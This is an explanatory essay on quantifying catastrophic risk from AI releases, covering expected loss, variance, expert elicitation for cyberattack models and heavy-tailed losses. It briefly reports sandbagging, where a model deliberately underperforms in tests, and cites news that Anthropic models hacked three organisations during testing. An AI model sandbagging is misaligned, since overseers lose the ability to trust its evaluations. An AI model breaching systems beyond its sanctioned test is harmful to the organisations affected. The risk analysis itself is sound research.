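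Besides limited liability, a company might ignore variance because its investors are diversified. If an investor holds equal stakes in 500 companies whose fortunes are independent, the ruin of one costs the investor 0.2% of the portfolio, and the portfolio's standard deviation is about 1/22 that of a single share. If the developer is one of these companies and pays extra to make its own losses less variable, the investor gives up some return for almost no reduction in risk. For this reason, Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral. On this view, large companies buy insurance mainly for services such as handling claims and preventing losses.

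An investor can't diversify away a loss that hits the whole market. Suppose an investor owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, and C would cost the other companies $45 billion, for instance by disabling payment systems they all use. The investor would lose $100 million on the developer and $450 million on the rest. The investor therefore has a selfish reason to treat C as a $55 billion event, even though the developer can lose only $10 billion.

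But $100 billion is small compared with the stock market. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had a market value above $1 trillion when Trout wrote, so C would barely affect a diversified investor, who would have little reason to pay extra to reduce its variance. For C, the investor's broader holdings matter mostly because they raise the expected loss the investor counts. Variance would matter more for an AI disaster that destroyed several trillion dollars of value at once.

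Diversified shareholders may not be the ones who decide how much to spend on testing. After Anthropic's share sale, a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share with no claim on profits. Founders usually have much of their wealth in the company they started, so they may be more averse to variance in its value than outside investors are. But they still can't lose more than their stake in the company.

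### What society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, made the calculation from society's side. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* to reduce the probability δ(*x*) that AI kills everyone. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of life if the person survives, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers. They are the percentage fall in the risk from spending 1% more, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, some 180 times yearly consumption per person.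 With a 1% risk and a fall of only 0.01%, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

The full model assumes that the danger comes once, after ten years, with a 1% chance of killing everyone if no one spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

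| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, such as an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is roughly $290 billion a year, or 15 times what Anthropic was spending on all its research in early 2026. In a third of the runs, the best amount was zero because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

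The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the calculation, since no one knows what share of the danger any given sum would remove. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari praised Jones's paper as "admirably bold" and pointed to the huge uncertainty about its parameters. Jones also considers all spending on reducing the risk, so the result doesn't show how much should go to testing.

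Jones calculates the benefit of spending as an expected value: the reduction in the probability of extinction times the value of the lives at stake. The model's utility function is curved, so each extra dollar of consumption is worth less than the one before. Economists often use such curves to represent aversion to risk, but here the curve only makes it more painful to give up a large share of consumption. With a linear function and the same value of life, the baseline answer would rise from 15.8% to about 21%.

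Jones's model also gives no extra weight to everyone dying at once, so its typical person would pay the same to avoid a 1% risk of death whether that risk is independent or shared by everyone. If 340 million Americans each faced an independent 1% risk, about 3.4 million would die, with a standard deviation of less than 2,000. If they instead faced a 1% risk of all dying together, the expected toll would still be 3.4 million, but the standard deviation would be about 34 million.

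Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on the distant future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones notes that AI companies' decisions impose huge losses on people outside the companies, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

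## Listing the harmful events and estimating them

The figures for A, B and C are invented. A real developer has to decide which events belong in its event table and estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, usually from few past cases. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

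Other industries have long experience of listing harmful events and estimating their risks. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear power and strongly recommended three to AI companies: typologies of known risks, matrices that rank risks by likelihood and consequence, and the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts separately, discuss them and then revise them.

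### Six steps from a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for producing statements such as "there is an X% chance that cyberattacks will cost more than $Y this year". They developed it on cyberattacks, which happen often enough to leave some data, and think it would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI.

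The first step is to choose scenarios. An analyst lists the combinations of attacker type, target type and method (560 for cyberattacks) and drops the implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded military systems. The analyst then favours scenarios that have been common in the past or in which AI would help attackers most.

In the second step, the analyst breaks each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate. For deliberate misuse, these are

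expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of its stages. If three stages each work half the time, one attempt in eight succeeds on average. Splitting an attack into more stages makes each one easier to estimate and shows where a defence would help most. But an analyst who spells out every stage may miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall guess.

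The third step is to estimate every quantity for a world without AI, using incident reports and past rates, and to have an expert review the results. To test whether such a review works, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

Fourth, the analyst chooses a measure of what AI can do. Red-teaming and trials that compare people working with and without AI would be the most informative, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested. The method relies on benchmarks because they are cheap and work for any model. A suitable benchmark includes tasks that the best models still fail.

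Experts then estimate how AI would change each quantity. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain piece of malware if it had a model that could reliably solve one benchmark task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

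The last step is to combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the expected yearly harm, but not how much the harm would vary from year to year by chance. The simulation therefore measures the variance of expected loss, which is smaller than the total variance.

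### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing weapons designs. The one they documented most fully involves criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data and demand a ransom. These are some of its estimates for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help:

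| Quantity | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |

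The researchers worked out these figures themselves and had an expert review them. To estimate the number of groups, they started with about 700 criminals and gangs who use ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of the 200 attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. That left about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. They estimated each group's attempts per year in three ways, getting 150 from the hours such a team could work, 350 from reports of successful attacks and 400 from how often the team would need a payout to stay motivated, and settled on 200.

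The most likely values give 2,000 attempts a year, the low values 75, and the high values 20,000. At the most likely values, about 8% of attempts, or 160 a year, would get as far as stealing the data.

Multiplying the most likely values underestimates the average when the ranges extend further above those values than below them. For quantities like these, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the low and high figures in the table were absolute limits, the averages would be 13.5 groups and 229 attempts per group. That makes about 3,100 attempts a year, about 50% more than the most likely values give.

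To estimate how AI would affect this scenario, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. They asked each expert to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, with ranges and reasons, and to repeat the estimates after a workshop led by experienced forecasters. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage differed much more than their estimates of probabilities, and differed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

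The width of an expert's range did not reliably indicate how far that expert's estimates were from the others'. If experts took disagreement into account, those furthest from the group would give the widest ranges, but the correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. Another expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

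The nine experts did not have time to do this for all nine scenarios. For the rest, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented expert profiles, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. If a developer's estimates for B differed by that much, it could calculate an expected loss of $20 million from one set of experts and $200 million from another.

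The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall may be an artefact of the experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off the upper end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same.

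The models also estimated the harm from a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on the two benchmarks, which was higher again. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks on one of them. AI has improved so much since then that the hypothetical AI may now be the better guide. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They assumed that attackers could get around an AI's safeguards, and they left out any new defences that companies might adopt in response.

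A developer would also have to adapt the result before putting it in an event table. The nine models compare a world with AI to a world without it, but the developer needs to know the difference its own release would make. Suppose B is an attack on a payment company that criminals try 20 times a year. With the AI models they already have, they get through each of three stages 10% of the time, so one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the yearly probability of a success is about 0.02. If the new AI model doubles their chance at one stage, the yearly probability rises to about 0.04. The release adds about 0.02, which is the figure for B in the table.

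### Events that nobody has listed

Choosing scenarios partly by how often they have happened makes them easier to estimate but favours familiar dangers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that no one has imagined. An analyst can assign probabilities only to events in the first two groups.

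Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues contrast AI with medicine. When regulators worry that a new drug will damage the liver, they already know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it, so only its probability is in doubt. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Probability theory requires outcomes that someone can describe and tell apart, and no one can yet describe all the possible outcomes of frontier AI.

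They propose to keep moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The process then repeats. American insurers already estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks. In 2024, the federal terrorism insurance programme gave them the street corner, date and wind direction of an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and asked them to estimate what they would lose.

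Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers to work independently of the underwriters. Storytellers might leave out anything that sounded far-fetched if they had to defend a probability for it. And an underwriter who had spent a month inventing a disaster might come to think it likely, since a vivid story is easy to believe even though each added detail makes it less probable. They hope that separate estimates will limit both alarm and complacency.

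They represent the losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. In its simplest form, harmful events arrive independently at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss drawn at random from the same distribution. If *N*(*t*) events have happened by time *t*, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + ... + *Z*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>

where each *Z* is the loss from one event. The expected total is the rate times the period times the average loss per event. In the invented release, events arrive at a rate of 0.5202 per release and cost $96 million on average, which gives the familiar $50 million.

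If no one had thought of C, the rate would fall only to 0.52, but the average loss would drop to $58 million and the expected total to $30 million. C contributes almost nothing to the number of incidents, so the developer couldn't detect the omission by comparing its table with the number it had seen, and would have to rely on someone thinking of C.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Even an event on the list may have the wrong probability, and for very unlikely events the error can be larger than the estimate. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the analysis is sound (it has nothing to do with event A). Then

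P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

The first term is the report's estimate times the chance that the report is right. The second is the chance that the report is wrong times the probability of catastrophe in that case. If both numbers in the second term are one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

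For event C, suppose the analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed and that C would have a probability of 1% if it were. The corrected probability is

0.0002 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000298

The correction adds about 0.0001 to C's probability, half the original estimate, and raises C's expected loss to nearly $30 million. The same correction would lower B's probability only from 0.02 to 0.0199.

The result for B shows that doubts about an analysis can lower an estimate as well as raise it, which Ord and colleagues accept in general. But when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value would be higher, so doubt nearly always raises it.

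A 1% chance of a flaw is probably too low for an estimate about AI. One analysis of biomedical papers, after adjusting for how closely different journals are scrutinised, put the retraction rate at between 0.1% and 1%, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate, so ten such calculations would have about a 1% chance of containing an error. They also distinguish calculation mistakes from models that leave out something important and theories that don't apply, and an estimate for C could have any of these flaws.

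The probability of C if the analysis is flawed is even harder to judge, and the corrected probability depends heavily on it. If both 1% figures were 5%, the corrected probability would be about 0.0027 and the expected loss $269 million. No data could show which figures are right. The formula is more useful for showing that a very low estimate needs a very reliable analysis than for producing a better estimate.

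A second analysis can help if it is independent of the first. If the two agree and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in ten thousand times, and the correction for C shrinks from 0.0001 to 0.000001. But two analyses of the same model are rarely independent. Both may rely on the same test results, and the model may have performed below its ability in those tests, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because it was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that if their risk models included this possibility, it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty.

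### Whether the numbers mislead

The people who produce such numbers give some of the best arguments against relying on them. Murray and colleagues have almost no data on harm from AI to check their results against, and they note that two methods can agree and both be wrong. The ranges they collect describe uncertainty about averages, so the ranges probably underestimate the total when losses have a heavy tail. Murray and colleagues would model extreme losses separately. They also had to define each scenario so narrowly that nine of them don't add up to the total cyber risk, the figure someone deciding on a release would want. Carpenter and colleagues would add that a table of precise probabilities can hide the events missing from it.

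The modellers reply that verbal estimates have the same weaknesses, which are harder to see. No later evidence can disprove a developer's claim that its model "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware, whereas a predicted tenfold increase in damage would have to be reviewed if the yearly totals didn't change. Numbers also let experts find the exact stage of an attack on which they disagree, and let regulators set limits. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would bring down an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues say that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop such methods.

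This reply is convincing for ransomware, which causes losses every year, but much less convincing for C. If the true probability of C were 0.002, ten times the figure in the table, there would still be a 90% chance that C had never happened after 50 releases, in which case the developer would have no reason to think its estimate was wrong. Aviation regulators can count near misses and test components. The closest equivalent for AI is to test the individual stages that lead to C. For instance, a trial could show whether novices with the model complete a laboratory procedure more often than novices without it. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such trials in cybersecurity before anyone runs them. Accurate predictions would support part of the estimate for C, but not the assumption that the estimate uses the right stages.

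A developer still has to judge the risk from C when it decides on a release, but it shouldn't assume 0.0002 is as well founded as a figure for ransomware.

### What to record for each event

Each row of an event table should therefore show how uncertain its probability is. For the invented release, the entries might be:

| Event | Average probability | Range of opinion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
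| A | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Incidents after earlier releases |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 or 0.11 | Stages of an attack, estimated by experts |
| C | 0.0002 | 0 or 0.0004 | Two competing accounts of what the model can do |

The point estimate should be the average, because expected loss depends on the average. Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value instead. The experts on B think its probability is most likely 0.01 but see a 10% chance that it is 0.11. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02, so a developer that used their best guess would underestimate the expected loss by half.

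For C, nobody believes the average, and a developer that recorded only 0.0002 would overlook that a test might settle the matter. The developer also needs these ranges to calculate the variance of expected loss.

The loss should also have a range, because C might cost $30 billion or $300 billion. Any correction for a flawed analysis belongs in a separate column, where a reader can replace the two guesses it depends on. The developer should also record the date and the AI abilities the experts had in mind, because estimates for the models of October 2025 may be of little use for a model released a year later.

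No one can give a probability for the events missing from the table, but the developer can record how many new events each team of scenario writers finds. If the last team found three serious events that no one had listed before, the table is probably still missing some.

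## Splitting the variance by event and by source

Once each event has a probability and a loss, a developer can work out how much of the release's variance comes from each. Insurers do this for hurricanes and earthquakes. Their software simulates possible catastrophes and lists a probability and a loss for each one. Mango (1998), in *An Application of Game Theory*, gives the formulas for turning such a list into a mean and a variance:

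expected loss = sum of *pL*

variance = sum of *p*(1 − *p*)*L*²

Each term in the second formula is the variance of a single event, and simply adding the terms is correct only if the events are independent. For the invented release, with variance in squared millions of dollars, the formulas give:

| Event | Expected loss | Share of the mean | Variance | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
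| A | $10 million | 20% | 100 | 0.005% |
| B | $20 million | 40% | 19,600 | 1% |
| C | $20 million | 40% | 1,999,600 | 99% |
| Total | $50 million | 100% | 2,019,300 | 100% |

The standard deviation of the whole release is the square root of 2,019,300, or about $1.42 billion. If the developer left A and B out of the table, the mean would fall by 60% but the standard deviation would fall by only half a percent.

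The variance estimate is therefore about as good as the estimate of C, the event the developer knows least about. Raising C's probability by a tenth, to 0.00022, adds about ten times as much variance as B contributes in total, and doubling C's loss would quadruple the variance from C.

C's dominance also widens the gap between the two safety programmes. For the release as a whole, halving B's probability lowers the standard deviation by $3.4 million, while halving C's lowers it by $411 million, about 120 times as much. When each event is considered separately, the ratio is only about ten, because standard deviations don't add up across events.

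### Events with a common cause

If events share a cause, the variance also includes their covariance, which measures how far two losses tend to be high or low together. For two losses *X* and *Y*,

Var(*X* + *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) + 2Cov(*X*, *Y*)

Suppose the same flaw causes both B and C, so that C never happens without B, but each is as likely as before. The covariance term then adds 2 × 1,000 × 100,000 × (0.0002 − 0.02 × 0.0002), or 39,200, which raises the variance of the release by about 2%. Within one release, a common cause makes little difference to the variance because C already accounts for nearly all of it.

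It matters much more when several developers share the cause. Mango took the formulas from the actuary Glenn Meyers, whose *The Competitive Market Equilibrium Risk Load Formula for Catastrophe Ratemaking* (1996) treats geographic concentration as the main source of an insurer's risk. An insurer with many customers on one coast can lose money on all of them in a single storm. If an event with probability *p* would cost the insurer *L* on one account and *M* on another, it adds *p*(1 − *p*)*LM* to the covariance between the two accounts' losses.

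The accounts could equally be five AI developers, each with its own event C. Their combined expected loss is $100 million whether or not the events are linked. If the events are independent, the combined variance is five times that of a single C and the standard deviation is about $3.2 billion. If one flaw sets off all five at once, the variance is 25 times that of a single C and the standard deviation is about $7.1 billion. The difference wouldn't appear in any one developer's event table, but a government or an insurer that covered all five would have to pay for all the losses together if one flaw set off every event.

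AI developers have already had failures with a common cause. The testing company Irregular said that breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a configuration error that gave models internet access during tests (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*). Anthropic reviewed its tests with Irregular and found three break-ins in more than 141,000 runs (Chan, 2026, Associated Press, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Counting the four companies' breaches as independent accidents would overestimate how often test setups go wrong and underestimate how many developers can be affected at once.

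Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was about two percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and more than five points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

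Some of the figures overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind models on 568 forecasting questions. But a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the errors would be correlated even if the models had nothing in common. All these studies measure ordinary mistakes, and no one knows whether disasters would be as closely correlated. Still, even a weak correlation matters when there are many developers. If the losses from the five C events had a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the variance of their total would be 40% higher than if they were independent.

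Shared mistakes also make some tests less reliable. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Using a grader from another company only partly solves this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead measures how differently 38 models construct their responses. Groups of five models chosen for their diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

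### Why an item's share can depend on the order

When losses are correlated, there is no single answer to how much variance each one adds. Mango shows this with two insurance accounts, a large one called X and a small one called Y:

| | Variance added if it comes first | Variance added if it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| X | 19,619,900 | 22,521,000 |
| Y | 377,959 | 3,279,059 |

The total is 22,898,959 in either order. But the contribution of whichever account comes second includes all of the covariance, so Y's contribution is almost nine times as large when Y comes second.

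An insurer that renews both customers' policies has no natural order in which to add them. If it treats each customer as the last to join, it counts the covariance twice, and the contributions add up to 13% more than the actual variance. Contributions to standard deviation, calculated the same way, add up to 5% less than the actual standard deviation. Since insurers charge extra for the variance or standard deviation that a customer adds, these errors affect premiums. Mango warns that the assumed order could even determine whether an insurer accepts a customer.

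His remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an item's contribution over every possible order of adding the items. For variance, this gives each item its own variance plus its covariance with each of the others, counted once.

A regulator that wanted to charge two developers for the variance they create would face the same choice. If one flaw would cause event C at both, the first developer to release a model adds 1,999,600 and the second adds three times as much, although their models are equally dangerous. Using the Shapley value, the regulator would charge each developer for 3,999,200. This method is less convincing when one developer is much larger. If the flaw would cost $1 billion at a small company and $100 billion at a large one, each company's Shapley value still includes half of the shared part of the variance. Mango's alternative divides that part in proportion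 to the losses, so the small company's share would be about 1%.

The order in which a developer counts independent events doesn't change how much variance each one adds, but it does change how much each adds to the standard deviation. A adds $10 million if the developer counts it first and about $35,000 if it comes after B and C. A developer comparing safety programmes by standard deviation should therefore measure how much each programme changes the standard deviation for the whole release.

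### Chance and ignorance

A developer can also split the variance by source. The law of total variance separates the part due to chance from the variance of expected loss. If *X* is the loss and *H* is whichever hypothesis about the model is true, then

Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *H*)] + Var(E[*X* | *H*])

where E means an average. To get the first term, the developer works out the variance of the loss under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighting each by its probability. The second term is the variance of expected loss.

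Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden fault. With the fault, C has a probability of 1%, and without it, C can't happen. The overall probability is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, as before. With the fault, the expected loss is $1 billion and the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100,000², or 99,000,000. Without it, both are zero. The two terms are therefore

average variance = 0.02 × 99,000,000 = 1,980,000

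variance of expected loss = 0.02 × 0.98 × 1,000² = 19,600

They add up to 1,999,600, exactly the variance that C had when the developer knew its probability to be 0.0002. The same total results from any other set of beliefs with the same average probability:

| What the developer believes about C's probability | Average variance | Variance of expected loss | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.0002 | 1,999,600 | 0 | 1,999,600 |
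| It is 0 or 0.0004, equally likely | 1,999,200 | 400 | 1,999,600 |
| It is 0.01 if there is a fault (2% chance), otherwise 0 | 1,980,000 | 19,600 | 1,999,600 |
| It is 1 if there is a fault (0.02% chance), otherwise 0 | 0 | 1,999,600 | 1,999,600 |

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, give the formula that explains this. Let *Y* be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let Θ be its uncertain probability. Then

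Var(*Y*) = E[Θ(1 − Θ)] + Var(Θ)

Multiplying out the first term gives E[Θ] − E[Θ²], and the second equals E[Θ²] − E[Θ]². When the two are added, the E[Θ²] terms cancel, leaving E[Θ](1 − E[Θ]), which depends only on the average probability. Sale and colleagues apply the split to programs that classify medical scans, where a large second term suggests that more labelled examples would help.

For a single all-or-nothing event, a developer's poor understanding of its model does not add to the total variance it faces. A developer that put a price on total variance would pay the same in all four rows of the table, although in the first row there is nothing left to learn about C's probability and in the last a test for the fault would show whether C was going to happen. Only the variance of expected loss distinguishes these cases, so an argument that a developer should test more because it understands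 its model poorly has to use that figure.

Howard (1988) argues in *Uncertainty about Probability* that, without further information, logical consistency requires using the average probability and not the median, which some people had recommended. The event table uses the average. With the hidden fault, the median probability of C is zero, so a developer that used the median would drop C from its table.

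Uncertainty about the size of a loss, by contrast, raises the total variance. For example, if C happened, it might have about a 26% chance of costing $300 billion and a 74% chance of costing $30 billion. The average cost if C happens is still $100 billion and the expected loss is still $20 million, but the variance of C rises to about 4,800,000, or 2.4 times what it was. Mango's formulas leave this out because they treat the loss from each event as fixed and known.

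### How to read the split

In the hidden-fault case, the variance of expected loss is only 1% of the total, and its square root is $140 million. Finding out about the fault could still be worth a lot, because its value depends on what the developer could do about it. The remaining 1,980,000 is a probability-weighted average of the variance under the two possible findings. The variance would be zero if the developer learned there was no fault and 99,000,000, about fifty times the original total, if it learned there was one.

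The split also depends on which question the developer asks. Slides from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, give the example of a crack in a weld, which spreads at a rate that depends on the condition of the metal around it. An engineer can treat that condition as random or as something an inspection could reveal. Similarly, a faulty model might cause C only if a user happens to give it a certain instruction. The 1,980,000 is the variance that remains after the developer learns whether the fault is there. If testers could also find the instruction and learn whether anyone would use it, some of that remainder would count as variance that information can remove.

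Two different states of knowledge can also produce the same split. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that the law of total variance is exact but summarises uncertainty through variances alone. For example, the developer might believe there is a 0.5% chance of a fault that gives C a probability of about 0.02, and that without the fault the probability is about 0.0001. The mean and variance of expected loss would be the same as for the original hidden fault. But ruling out this fault would leave about half the risk of C, while ruling out the original would remove all of it. The developer should therefore record the hypotheses as well as the variance.

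### More than one release

Actuaries use the same split to decide how far a customer's own claims should affect the premium. They call the average variance the expected value of the process variance, and the variance of expected loss the variance of the hypothetical means. An open actuarial textbook explains the method in *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*. Over *n* years, the variance of a customer's average yearly loss is

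variance of hypothetical means + process variance/*n*

Luck evens out over time, leaving the lasting difference between safe and dangerous customers. The premium is based on a weighted average of the customer's own record and the average for similar customers. The customer's own record gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + *K*), where *n* is the number of observations and *K* is the process variance divided by the variance of the hypothetical means.

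For the hidden fault, *K* is 1,980,000/19,600, or about 101, so the developer would learn about the fault very slowly by waiting to see what happens. If each new model inherited any such fault from the one before, 50 releases without C would lower the developer's estimate of C's probability only from 0.0002 to about 0.00013, because its own record would have a weight of only a third.

Over many releases, uncertainty about the probability increases the total variance. If the developer knew that C had a probability of exactly 0.0002 in every release, the standard deviation of the loss over 100 releases would be about $14 billion. With the inherited fault, the standard deviation would be about $20 billion, although the expected loss is $2 billion in both cases.

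Several developers could have the same fault, perhaps because they used the same training data. If the fault gave each of them an independent 1% chance of C, the covariance between any two developers' losses would equal the variance of expected loss, 19,600. For five developers, this would raise the combined variance by 4%. A flaw that set off all five disasters at once would raise it far more.

But if C happened at one of the five developers, the other four would know that their models had the fault too, and would raise their own estimates of C's probability fiftyfold, from 0.0002 to 0.01. Howard makes the same point about nuclear power stations, where one plant's failure can greatly increase the probability an analyst should give to another's.

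## When a few extreme losses make the variance unreliable

The event table lists a single loss of $100 billion for C, so C's variance is easy to calculate. A real catastrophe could cost almost any amount above some minimum. If the largest losses are likely enough, the variance depends mostly on the maximum loss the analyst assumes.

### Pareto tails and the assumed maximum

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is *m*, the probability that the loss *X* exceeds some larger amount *x* is

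P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)<sup>α</sup>

where α is the tail index. With an index of 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. With an index of 2, it is a hundredth as likely. A lower index therefore means a heavier tail. At an index of 1 or below, the probabilities fall too slowly to offset the growing losses, and the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, so it is infinite at an index of 2 or below.

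No real loss is infinite, because there is only so much property to destroy and only so many people to harm. An analyst can therefore cut the distribution off at a maximum loss *M*, which makes both quantities finite. For an index of 1.5 and a minimum loss of 1, they are very nearly

mean = 3(1 − 1/√*M*)

average squared loss = 3(√*M* − 1)

The variance is the average squared loss minus the square of the mean. Raising the maximum loss *M* from 10,000 to 1,000,000 moves the mean only from 2.97 to 3.00 but multiplies the average squared loss by ten, from 297 to 2,997. Losses between the two maximums have a probability of about one in a million, yet they account for nine tenths of the new average squared loss. There is only a 1% chance that a record of 10,000 past losses would include one that large.

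| Tail index | Mean, *M* = 10,000 | Mean, *M* = 1,000,000 | Average squared loss, *M* = 10,000 | Average squared loss, *M* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 297 | 2,997 |
| 0.9 | 13.6 | 26.8 | 20,600 | 3.3 million |

At an index of 2.5, the maximum hardly matters. At 0.9, even the mean depends on it.

A heavy tail also limits what a developer gains by fixing faults as they appear. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* imagines a fire insurer that prevents every kind of fire it has already seen but still expects to lose an infinite amount, because the rarest fires cause nearly all the damage. The post's figures (a $5 million month once a year and a $25 million month once a decade) imply an index of about 1.4, which makes the mean finite. The argument does hold for variance, though. With an index of 1.5 and a maximum of 1,000,000,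 preventing every loss below 1,000 would remove 97% of the mean but only 3% of the average squared loss. Several commenters replied that an insurer can't owe more than the sum of its policy limits. If a developer counts only its own losses, they are also capped, because it can't lose more than it has.

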